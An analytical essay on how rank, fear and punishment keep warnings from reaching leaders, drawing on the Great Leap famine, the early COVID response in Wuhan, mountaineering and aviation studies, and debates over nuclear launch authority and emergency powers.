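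Fear of punishment is the most obvious reason warnings fail to reach rulers. In January 1937, Soviet census-takers counted about 162 million people, several million fewer than Stalin expected, partly because so many had died in the famine of 1932 and 1933. Stalin suppressed the result, and his police arrested the statisticians in charge and shot several of them. Two years later, their successors reported 170 million.

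People also distort what they report when the worst they risk is a smaller bonus. The economist Canice Prendergast showed how in a 1993 model of "yes men". In the model, a manager who cannot check a worker's findings rewards the worker for coming close to the manager's own impression. The worker therefore reports something between the truth and what the manager probably believes. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, point out that a rational manager expects this flattery and allows for it, and so learns less than the worker knows but is not systematically misled. A manager who wants to believe the flattery does not correct for it and can be systematically misled.

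In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied how people hide their opinions from one another as well as from their rulers, which he called "preference falsification". Suppose ten engineers privately think a reactor is unsafe. One will speak up regardless, and one will never speak. Two will speak once two colleagues have, and the other six have thresholds of three, four, five, six, seven and eight colleagues. Only the first engineer speaks, so the manager thinks the other nine are content. If one of the engineers who needed two colleagues had needed only one, nine would have spoken. Kuran used a similar example to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the rulers.

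Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, considered this from the ruler's side in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a dictator, the more reason they have to fake loyalty, so a feared dictator cannot tell supporters from enemies. Wintrobe called this the "dictator's dilemma". He thought dictators respond partly by buying loyalty, for instance by paying some groups more than they could earn under anyone else. But these supporters then have a lot to lose by bringing bad news.

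In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of close-knit groups value agreement so much that they suppress their doubts even without threats or bribes. One of his main examples was John F. Kennedy's decision to let about 1,400 Cuban exiles invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger opposed the plan in memos but said little in the meetings, and the president's brother told him to stop pressing the point. During the Cuban missile crisis the next year, Kennedy asked his advisers to challenge one another and sometimes stayed away so that they could talk more freely.

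Experiments support only part of Janis's theory. In 1977, Matie Flowers gave small teams a difficult personnel problem. Teams used more of the available facts and suggested more solutions when the leader encouraged different views instead of pushing one. Whether the members already knew each other made little difference, although Janis had thought closeness was the main cause of groupthink.

Even if a junior speaks up, a powerful person may not listen. Psychologists measure how much people use advice by asking them to estimate a number, showing them someone else's estimate and letting them revise their own. If you guess that a jar holds 100 coins, your adviser says 200 and you settle on 130, you have given the advice a weight of 30%.

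Kelly See and colleagues published four studies of power and advice-taking in 2011. In one, they asked coworkers of working professionals how well those professionals took advice. In two others, they experimentally gave some participants a greater sense of power. People with more power took less advice in all four studies, apparently because they were more confident, and in the fourth their final estimates were also less accurate. In 2012, Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick reported that people who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as much as advice from novices, whereas other people gave the experts more weight.

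Two teams found the same pattern, but no one seems to have run a large replication with methods fixed in advance. Some related findings have held up badly. In 2015, Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested 200 people and could not reproduce a famous result that standing in a powerful pose changes hormones and makes people take more risks. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The survey of real workplaces is somewhat reassuring, but we can't tell from it whether power makes people ignore advice or whether people who ignore advice get promoted.

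### The Great Leap famine

In 1957, Mao Zedong invited people to criticise the Chinese Communist Party. He got much more criticism than he expected, and from June the party branded nearly half a million people, many of them officials, as "rightists". It took away their jobs and sent many to labour camps. The following year, Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to increase farm and factory output very quickly.

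Local officials competed to announce miraculous harvests, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. On 8 June 1958, according to Fan and colleagues, a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, a claim for rice in Guangdong had reached about 450 tonnes per hectare, roughly 60 times the average Chinese rice yield today. All 22 provinces in their data overstated their 1958 harvests, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong).

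Mao and his colleagues knew that officials were exaggerating the harvest, but not by how much. In November 1958, Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for the exaggeration and still estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes. He guaranteed Mao at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million. The leaders worried about what to do with the surplus they thought they had, and in 1959 farmers sowed about a tenth less land with grain.

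The government bought grain from the villages under quotas that rose with the reported harvests. When officials could not find enough, they accused farmers of hiding it and searched their homes. In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the Great Leap Forward and the false reports. Mao purged him. Local officials were frightened and kept reporting large harvests.

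China's 1959 harvest was 15% smaller than the previous year's, yet the country exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Estimates of the total death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*).

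Fan and colleagues compared two flows of grain to find out who knew about the famine. The central government decided how much grain each province had to send elsewhere. Provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to their own villages, and the central government mostly did not see those figures. By 1959, provinces with worse famine were selling more back, so their officials evidently knew that people were starving. But the central government did not start favouring the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

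This suggests that Beijing did not know, though the evidence would look the same if Beijing knew and did not care. Fan and colleagues doubt that Mao would knowingly have starved the peasants who were his main supporters. They note that he later asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), the historian Frank Dikötter argues that the leaders knew much more. Some reports of food shortages reached Beijing in 1959. The government told local officials to deal with the shortages, and a few months later the officials reported that they had.

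The director of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial colleagues to report whatever figures pleased their leaders, but to keep the real ones in case the central government asked for them.

Meng and colleagues focus more on how the quotas worked. They calculate that in 1959 the villages kept enough grain for about 2,300 calories per person per day, almost three times what they think people needed to stay alive. Yet millions starved, and death rates were higher in the regions that produced more food per person. They attribute this to the government setting quotas in advance, based on past harvests, and taking a larger share from fertile regions.

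An invented example shows how this could kill people. Suppose two regions have equal populations, one with fertile land and one with poor land. The government expects harvests of 400 kg of grain per person in the fertile region and 250 kg in the poor one. It plans to leave each with 200 kg, so it sets quotas of 200 kg and 50 kg. If both harvests fall short by a fifth, the regions produce 320 kg and 200 kg. After meeting the quotas, the fertile region has 120 kg left and the poor one has 150 kg. If people need 130 kg to survive, people in the fertile region starve, even though the two regions together have enough for everyone. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32% to 43% of the deaths.

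Fan and colleagues found that the amount of grain the government took followed the harvests except in 1959 and 1960. After severe floods in 1954, for example, the government reduced the amount it took from Hubei from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent grain there. This suggests that false reports were a bigger problem than slow ones, although rigid quotas could cause a famine even if every official were honest, if news travelled too slowly for the government to change them.

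Some of the pressure to lie came from the central government. In *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, Liu and Zhou (2019) found that the central government gave most counties unrealistically high grain yield targets, and that higher targets led to more excessive procurement and more famine.

Officials may have tried to meet such targets because they wanted promotion. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who had more to gain from a promotion. The alternates' provinces had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher, and the paper attributed nearly 17% of the excess death rate to political rank. However, the editors of the American Political Science Review, which published the paper, warned in 2023 that it may contain errors that make its core findings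 unreliable, and the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, reported a gap three times as large among officials who ranked close to the dividing line, but this support comes from a co-author of the first paper.

There is better evidence that officials were afraid. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) compares 1,389 counties by how many people the party had purged as rightists. The counties had much the same ranks and belonged to the same party, but the amount of punishment varied. Where the party had purged more people, officials were more likely to announce a record yield in the *People's Daily* and to take so much grain that villagers had too little left. An increase from 55 to 226 victims in a county was associated with a famine death rate about 8% higher, or roughly 28 deaths per thousand people a year instead of 26.

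He and Wu also checked whether these counties were simply more violent. Two earlier campaigns of repression, which had no direct link to grain policy, did not predict higher famine deaths. Counties that the Communists captured later in the civil war had more purge victims and more deaths in 1960 than similar counties just across the old front line.

An 8% difference is small compared with a famine that more than doubled the average county's death rate in 1960. But officials in counties with few victims must also have known about the purge, so comparing counties doesn't measure the fear that all the officials shared.

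Ties to the people they governed may have made some officials less obedient. Hu, Yao and You (2023), in *Social Embeddedness, Local Officials and China's Great Famine*, found significantly lower death rates in counties whose officials came from the area. These officials applied the quotas more flexibly and spent more on relief. They held the same posts as officials from elsewhere, but they probably cared more about their neighbours and knew more about their situation.

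### Wuhan, December 2019 and January 2020

After officials concealed the spread of SARS, a deadly coronavirus, in 2002 and 2003, China built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to national health authorities. It was supposed to prevent local officials from hiding another outbreak.

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began seeing pneumonia cases they could not explain. Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist, reported her first cases on 27 December. Three days later, Ai Fen, the head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report that mentioned a SARS coronavirus. She sent it to a colleague, and that evening Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, warned his former classmates in a private chat. The city's health commission told hospitals that day to look for similar cases but forbade them to release information without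 permission.

National health officials therefore learned of the outbreak quickly, and on 31 December they sent experts to Wuhan. Oxford University Press calls this an "excellent head start" in its description of *Wuhan*, a 2024 book by the political scientist Dali Yang.

On 1 January, the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and national television repeated the news. Ai's hospital reprimanded her. On 3 January, the police made Li sign a statement that his comments were false, and the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the disease without approval. Li went back to work, caught the virus and died on 7 February.

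Wuhan's health commission announced no new cases between 6 and 16 January, while the city and then the province held their annual political meetings. Early criteria for counting cases emphasised a link to the seafood market where many of the first patients had worked or shopped. This made it harder to confirm infections among people who had never been there, whose cases would have been the best evidence that the virus spread from person to person.

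On 14 January, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a private teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to documents the Associated Press later obtained. The public did not learn until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. In the meantime, a Wuhan neighbourhood held a banquet for about 40,000 families. By the time the government closed off the city on 23 January, about five million people had left.

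The delay probably led to many more infections. In a 2020 paper in *Nature*, Shengjie Lai and colleagues used a computer model to estimate that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if the government had introduced the same restrictions a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had introduced them three weeks earlier.

Yang blames China's political structure, its bureaucratic procedures and cognitive biases, according to Ran's review of *Wuhan*. The police warnings clearly punished dissent, but the rules could delay information even when nobody made a threat. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on television that a local government could disclose such information only once authorised. There was also real uncertainty in the first days about how easily the disease spread, though hospitals added to it by not telling visiting experts about infected staff.

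The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed the response to COVID-19 at the request of WHO's member states. Its *Second report on progress* (2021) concluded that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. It also criticised other governments, many of which did little for weeks after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, even though every health ministry in the world had received the warning by then.

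### Higher summits and more deaths

In famines and epidemics, the effects of rank are hard to separate from those of censorship and fear. Mountaineering is a useful comparison because climbers can argue with the expedition leader without risking imprisonment.

In 2015, Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky published a study of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. The records ran from 1905 to 2012, according to Nestler's *f (Expedition Leader) = Authority + Open Ear*. The researchers used data on national values to estimate how much people in each country accept hierarchy. Expeditions from more hierarchical countries got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers also died.

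*The power of hierarchy in high-pressure situations*, from Swaab's business school, INSEAD, reports the researchers' explanation that a clear hierarchy helps a team reach the top by improving co-ordination and reducing conflict, but also discourages junior climbers from mentioning problems that the leader has missed. When the researchers asked expert climbers from 27 countries what they would expect from a hierarchical team, the climbers predicted better co-ordination but less sharing of information.

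The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the environment, attitudes to risk and differences between expeditions and countries. It did not appear among solo climbers, who have no leader to obey. This makes the explanation more plausible, but the researchers knew only the climbers' home countries, not what they said to each other on the mountain. They also could not test commercial expeditions separately. Anicich told Nestler that hierarchy might matter more on these, since clients who hardly know each other need a strong leader but may also defer too much to one.

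Supporters and critics of strong authority can both use this result. A climbing team that turns back can try again next year, so a few extra summits would not justify many extra deaths. A rescue team might reasonably accept the greater risk of deaths among its members, because more people could die if it failed to reach them.

### Keeping ranks and hearing bad news

Abolishing ranks is not a very promising solution. Google once tried to do without managers and gave up after a few months, according to INSEAD. In an operating theatre, a surgeon has to be in charge because conflicting orders could kill the patient. But surgical teams put a nurse in charge of the safety checklist, so that someone of lower rank has a specific right to interrupt.

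The 1977 Tenerife crash showed airlines how dangerous deference to a captain could be. A KLM captain began to take off in fog, and his flight engineer asked whether a Pan Am jumbo jet was still on the runway. The captain insisted it was not, and nobody in the cockpit questioned him further. The two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

A later study by the US National Transportation Safety Board suggests this was part of a wider problem. It reviewed 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew had made mistakes. The captain was flying in about four-fifths of them, although captains and first officers commonly take turns. First officers may have been slower to correct captains than captains were to correct first officers, but captains may also have taken over in more difficult conditions. Airlines now train captains to ask for other views and junior crew to challenge their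 captains, but the captain remains in command.

Aircraft carriers have stricter ranks than airlines. In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied how US Navy carriers avoid most serious accidents, even though jets land on a short, moving deck with a young and constantly changing crew. They called carriers and similar workplaces "high-reliability organisations". The crew follows the chain of command during routine work. When many planes are landing and something goes wrong, the person who knows most about the problem decides what to do, even if they are junior. Anyone on deck can stop flight operations that look unsafe.

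People will use this right only if they expect their superiors to thank them for it. On the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the planes in the air to bases on land while the crew searched for it. The next day, they commended him at a formal ceremony for reporting his own mistake.

Governments preparing for a rare catastrophe would find it harder to work this way. A carrier's crew lands planes thousands of times a year and quickly sees the result of a mistake, whereas a government may never have faced the disaster it is preparing for. Researchers also chose to study carriers because of their good safety record, so they may have missed organisations that had the same habits and failed anyway. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found a troubling number of near-accidents involving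 American nuclear weapons. People often failed to learn from them because they wanted to protect themselves and their organisations from blame.

### Is the problem rank or punishment?

Rank alone can hinder warnings. The flight engineer at Tenerife had no reason to fear prison, and Wuhan's mayor could blame a rule that required him to wait. Airlines and aircraft carriers have been able to reduce this problem without abolishing ranks because junior staff who raise a false alarm can usually expect to keep their jobs.

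Punishment probably does more harm, because it also stops the remedies from working. China's reporting system let doctors bypass local officials, but it could not protect them from the police. The comparison by He and Wu also supports this, since Chinese counties with similar ranks had more deaths where the party had punished more people. High rank did not protect Peng Dehuai either.

A dictator could decide to tolerate bad news, but subordinates would have to believe the tolerance will last, and nobody can hold the dictator to it. A naval officer who punished an honest seaman would have to answer to other officers, and ultimately to an elected government. Mao answered to hardly anyone when he invited criticism in 1957, and within months he was punishing the people who had offered it. Officials who remembered this had good reason not to report starvation two years later, even if Mao would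 have wanted to know.

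## Do emergencies call for a single decision-maker?

Supporters of strong authority argue that one person must be able to act for everyone in an emergency, because even a warning that reaches the right person can leave almost no time to respond. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. A committee could not protect anyone if it was still debating when the warheads landed. Floods and epidemics allow days instead of minutes, but a parliament may need weeks to pass a law.

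The argument for a single decision-maker is most convincing for actions that people can undo. A mayor who evacuates a city because of a false alarm can let everyone go home the next day, but NTI's *Nuclear Use Authority* points out that nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch.

The argument also depends on how much people can settle beforehand. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry gives the example of CPR. A bystander who has learned it can start within seconds, because doctors worked out what to do long before. Preparation can therefore allow a fast response without giving anyone special authority, but only for emergencies that somebody has foreseen.

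### How a US president can order a nuclear strike

The Congressional Research Service, which briefs American lawmakers, describes roughly these steps for responding to an attack:

1. Warning systems detect what looks like an attack, and the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders.
2. They describe the attack and the possible responses. A military aide who is always close by carries the "football", a case that reportedly contains prepared war plans.
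3. The president picks a plan, or asks Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare another if there is time.
4. The president proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit" and gives the order.
5. Strategic Command passes the order on, and crews launch the weapons.

Some analysts think the US president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Advisers can object to a launch order, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it. Officers must refuse an order that breaks the laws of war. In 2017, General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said he would respond to an illegal order by offering the president alternatives (Insinna, 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*). Robert Kehler, an earlier head of the command, also thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to discussion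 and a changed order than to a refusal.

A president who wanted to strike first could do so without waiting for warning of an attack. The president might then have days to consult others, but the law does not require consultation.

The rules for launching nuclear missiles are stricter for officers than for the US president. Two officers in a missile control centre must act together to launch, so that neither can start a war alone. In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for this job, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

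### Why one person has this power

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a limit on generals. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered the military not to drop a third atomic bomb without his express permission. The National Security Council made presidential control official policy in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Giving the decision to one elected civilian was a large improvement, because if several generals could each have started a nuclear war, the most aggressive of them would have decided for everybody.

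Once the Soviet Union could destroy American bomber bases and missiles in a surprise attack, planners wanted the president to be able to launch quickly, before the weapons were lost. But an enemy could also try to prevent retaliation by killing the president. Eisenhower therefore gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they were attacked and could not reach him. Letting more people launch made retaliation harder to prevent, but it weakened civilian control.

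The nine nuclear states have settled this in different ways, although much of what outsiders know about them is uncertain.

| State | Who can order a launch |
|---|---|
| United States, France | The president alone |
| Britain | The prime minister, who also leaves sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if an attack destroys the government |
| Russia | The president, though the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have launch briefcases, and analysts are unsure whether he needs their help |
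| China | The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, probably with the agreement of other party leaders |
| India | A political council that the prime minister chairs |
| Pakistan | A group of ministers and military chiefs, in which the army has the most influence |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, but a 2022 law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system |
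| Israel | Unknown, since the government does not admit to having the weapons |

Britain's letters of last resort show that a country can threaten nuclear retaliation without requiring anyone to decide in ten minutes. New prime ministers write them soon after taking office, when they have time to think, to tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. This works because Britain always keeps at least one armed submarine hidden at sea.

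North Korea's law takes the argument from speed further. If even one person is too slow, the fastest system has no human decision-maker. The United States has rejected such a system. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* by Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment while in government.

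### Scarry's argument against nuclear monarchy

Scarry thinks no launch procedure could make nuclear weapons compatible with democracy. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), she argues that the US Constitution allows war only if Congress declares it and a large part of the population is willing to fight it. She bases the second condition on the right to bear arms, which she reads as a way of spreading military power across the population. A president who wants to invade a country has to persuade many thousands of people to go, and they can argue, desert or refuse.

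Nuclear weapons remove both checks, because a president and a small number of officers can kill millions of people before anyone else knows. Scarry compares this to monarchy and wants citizens to use the Constitution to get rid of the weapons.

Her practical point doesn't depend on her unusual reading of the right to bear arms. Conventional wars do require a great deal of co-operation, which people can withdraw during the war.

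Congress has restrained presidents less than her account suggests. It last declared war in 1942, and presidents have fought many wars since. In August 1964, it gave Lyndon Johnson broad authority to use force in Vietnam after two reported attacks on American ships, the second of which almost certainly never happened. The House voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2. Hundreds of members relied on the same false report, so their votes added little protection.

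### Two officers who did not escalate

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had not received the American message explaining that the charges were signals, the air on board was hot and foul, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow.

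Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that Savitsky thought war might have started and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, helped calm him down, and the submarine surfaced.

Historians have not established that any rule required three officers to agree before firing, although popular versions say one did and that Arkhipov alone refused. Moscow had officially reserved the decision for itself, but surviving officers disagreed about what their commanders had told them privately. Some also doubted that Savitsky came close to firing. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after B-59 surfaced, when American planes flew low over it, firing their guns and dropping flares. He said a captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack.

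If Orlov was right, one sensible colleague may have prevented a nuclear war in a few minutes, so a second opinion need not take long. But Arkhipov was on that submarine because of his job with the whole brigade, and three other submarines carried nuclear torpedoes without him on board. The incident therefore also supports central control, since coded locks that only Moscow could open would have protected against an unauthorized launch on all four.

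In the second case, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles and he did not trust the new system. Ground radar never confirmed the attack. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the false reports.

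Petrov had no power to launch anything, although people often say he refused to. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have retaliated on a satellite warning alone, without confirmation from radar. If he is right, an officer who reported the warning as real might have caused a quarter of an hour of fear but no war. But tensions were high. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the leaders were worried about an American surprise attack.

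Petrov could not veto a launch, but he could stop a warning from spreading. An official who stops a warning during a famine or an epidemic may cause many deaths. Petrov was right to do it because the warning was false and might have led to something irreversible. He later said he had been only about half sure it was false. If the attack had been real, his leaders would have lost several minutes because of his report.

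American officers received similar false alarms in 1979, when training data got into the live warning system, and in 1980, when a computer chip failed. Every warning of a large nuclear attack so far has been false. Even if one in 20 such warnings were real, a leader who always launched at once would start a war by mistake 19 times out of 20.

Defenders of prompt launch reply that the ability to retaliate quickly may be why no real attack has come. They add that a president can always choose to wait, and would probably not treat an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. The United States could wait and still retaliate, because its submarines at sea would have hundreds of warheads even if an attack destroyed every missile on land. According to Dumbacher, the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that U.S. forces did not depend on launching under attack. Waiting is still risky, since an attack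 might kill the president or cut communications with the submarines.

### Would a second signature help?

Most current proposals deal only with first strikes, where the argument from speed is much weaker than it is for retaliation. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University suggested that the defence secretary should certify that a first-strike order came from the president, and that the attorney general should certify that it was legal.

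Representative Scott Peters introduced a similar bill, the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, in May 2025. With limited exceptions, it would bar the government from spending money on a first strike unless the defence secretary sent a certification to congressional leaders. Peters (2026) argues in *Nuclear war shouldn’t come down to just one person* that this would prevent an impulsive strike without weakening the country's defence.

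A stricter bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to authorise a first strike in advance. Markey (2025) also proposed amending a defence bill to include a version that would require Congress to declare war and expressly authorise the strike.

The main weakness of a second signature is that presidents choose their defence secretaries and could replace one who refused to sign. In any chain of approvals, a second reviewer adds little if the first controls him or if both make the same mistakes. But finding a replacement takes time, and a few hours' delay could be very valuable if the president was drunk or in a rage. In 1974, when Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and about to lose office, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out a launch order. He had no clear legal authority to do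 so, and a certification law would have given him some.

Congress is harder to replace, but consulting it has other drawbacks. A public debate would warn the enemy. If American intelligence found that another country was about to launch, there might be no time for a vote. Some allies without nuclear weapons also want the United States to be willing to use nuclear weapons first to defend them. Lawyers disagree about how far Congress can restrict a commander-in-chief.

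These objections are serious, but they matter only in the rare case where a president faces an emergency that only a nuclear first strike could solve and that leaves no time to consult anyone. Conventional weapons would often be an alternative. It is easier to imagine a president wrongly believing that such an emergency had arisen than to imagine a real one.

Congress is unlikely to pass reform for now. Dumbacher cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority, but few members of Congress had signed on to the bills. PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Bill Overview* listed the Peters bill as still in committee in mid-2026, and any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

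The war with Iran has made the question more urgent. When the *New York Times* asked Donald Trump in January 2026 whether anything limited his global powers, he answered, "My own morality. My own mind", according to Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*. In 2025, he had told the United Nations that "we just can't ever use" nuclear weapons. In late October 2026, more than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). The organisers said that Trump had repeatedly threatened one.

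In November, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a House-passed resolution to curb Trump's war powers in Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*. The vote was about the war in general, but senators voted largely along party lines, which suggests that a president whose party controls Congress might also get its permission for a first strike.

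### The stomp reflex

Floods, earthquakes and epidemics leave more time to decide than missiles do, but governments often respond to them by giving the executive special powers. Kemp (2021) argues in *The 'Stomp Reflex'* that rulers in a crisis instinctively strengthen those at the top and restrict everyone else. By his count, during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, 32 countries used soldiers or military ordnance to enforce the rules, 28 censored the internet and 22 used drones to watch for rule-breakers.

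Kemp does not oppose all drastic measures, and he accepts that lockdowns saved millions of lives and that most people supported them. He objects to force, secrecy and surveillance, which he thinks governments adopt for their own benefit. He cites a review of 20 kinds of pandemic measures that ranked police and army interventions, surveillance and activating an emergency response among the seven least effective. But governments often introduced several measures within days of one another, so researchers had difficulty separating their effects.

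He also argues that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. Hitler obtained emergency decrees in 1933, and the state of emergency lasted the 12 years of his rule. In February 2020, a month before declaring a national emergency over COVID-19, the United States had 32 others in force, some of them decades old. Many of these only support sanctions on foreigners, so the country was freer than one might infer from the number.

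The Roman Republic had more success with temporary dictators. Over about 300 years, it appointed dictators 95 times, each time to deal with a particular problem, such as an approaching army. They had sweeping powers but could serve for only six months, and the Senate kept control of the money. Kemp says they rarely abused the office, though its later misuse helped to end the Republic. This is a fairly good record for one-person rule in an emergency, and it depended on others being able to end that rule.

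### Who panics in a disaster?

Sociologists have studied disasters since the 1950s and found that mass panic is rare, although governments often justify emergency powers by saying that people will panic. Neighbours usually do much of the early rescue work, before any official arrives.

In a 2008 paper, Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that people should pay more attention to "elite panic". Leaders may fear that the public will panic, they may cause panic, or they may panic themselves. In each case their power makes the mistake more harmful, because a frightened leader can do things most people can't, such as send soldiers into a city.

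After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, for example, officials and journalists repeated rumours of murder and rape among the people sheltering in the Superdome stadium. Most of the rumours turned out to be false. Two days after the storm, the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters instead. A few days later, police shot six unarmed people on and near the Danziger Bridge, killing two.

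Examples like this show that elite panic happens, but not how often. Researchers are more likely to write about an official who sent troops against survivors than about one who calmly sent boats. Katrina also shows the damage that weak authority can do. City, state and federal officials argued over who was in charge while people waited on their roofs for help.

### Do emergency powers save lives?

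About nine in ten national constitutions have provisions for emergencies. In *Emergencies*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that more people died in natural disasters where constitutions gave the executive more emergency power. They had expected fewer deaths, because a government that can seize boats and enter private land ought to rescue people faster.

The study used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Each observation was one country in a year when a disaster affected at least one person in every thousand. Each constitution received two scores. The first measured how easy it was to declare an emergency, based on who could declare it, who had to agree and what reasons the constitution allowed. The second measured the powers the executive gained, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, taking property or censoring the press.

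Larger disasters kill more people, so Bjørnskov and Voigt allowed for the number of people affected, along with population, income, geography, type of government, deaths in the previous year and other factors. A higher second score was still strongly associated with more deaths, mainly because of the power to suspend rights. The ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference overall.

The ease of declaring an emergency seemed to matter more in sudden disasters such as earthquakes and floods. The study puts deaths at 15% of the people affected where declaring an emergency is very easy. This is too high for a normal death rate, since even the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, one of the deadliest on record, killed about 6% of the people it affected. The calculations use logarithms, so the figure may mean that doubling the number of people affected raises deaths by about 11%.

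Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. In 1930, a hurricane destroyed much of Santo Domingo less than three weeks after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic. He declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and used the crisis to build a dictatorship that lasted until 1961. Censorship could also hide where people need help, and seizing property could discourage private relief.

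Cause and effect might run the other way if countries with deadly disasters wrote stronger emergency powers into their constitutions. The study found almost no relationship between the strength of these powers and the share of the population that disasters affected, which makes this less likely. But equally large earthquakes can kill very different numbers of people in two countries if only one enforces its building code. If governments that neglect building codes also tend to write themselves generous emergency powers, the deaths might result from that neglect rather than from the constitution. The study can't fully rule this out because it mostly compares different countries.

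The explanation is also less certain because deaths did not differ significantly according to whether the government had declared an emergency. If the special powers themselves caused the deaths, their effect should be largest when governments are entitled to use them. Perhaps governments with such constitutions behave the same way without a declaration, as Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect, or perhaps the constitutions reflect some other problem. The estimates for declared emergencies were also imprecise, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

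Presidential democracies lost fewer lives than parliamentary ones, although presidents are usually harder to remove than prime ministers. The study is therefore better evidence against letting governments suspend rights in a disaster than against putting one person in charge of the rescue. It also provides little evidence about a pandemic much worse than COVID-19, or any other catastrophe larger than those in the data.

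### Emergency powers with limits

Gregory Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, defends governors' emergency powers in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*. All 50 American governors used such powers during the pandemic, and 16 states later reduced them. Schwab thinks the reductions were a mistake. He imagines tornadoes that flatten several towns in Kentucky, where a governor's disaster orders now expire after 30 days unless the legislature extends them. Legislators there work part-time and might not return to vote, in which case the state's response and federal aid could stall. In some states, orders expire after as few as ten days.

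In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges and legislators should usually defer to the executive in an emergency because they know less and act more slowly. They also doubt that emergency powers steadily accumulate, since Americans regained most of their liberties after the Civil War and both world wars. But that later recovery did not protect the roughly 120,000 people of Japanese descent whom the government interned during the Second World War, with the Supreme Court's approval. Their internment shows that judges can defer too much.

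An expiry date limits emergency powers only if the person who holds them cannot renew them alone. American national emergencies expire after a year, but the president can extend them every year. Congress can vote to end one, but the president can veto that vote, as Trump did in 2019 to keep his emergency at the Mexican border in force.

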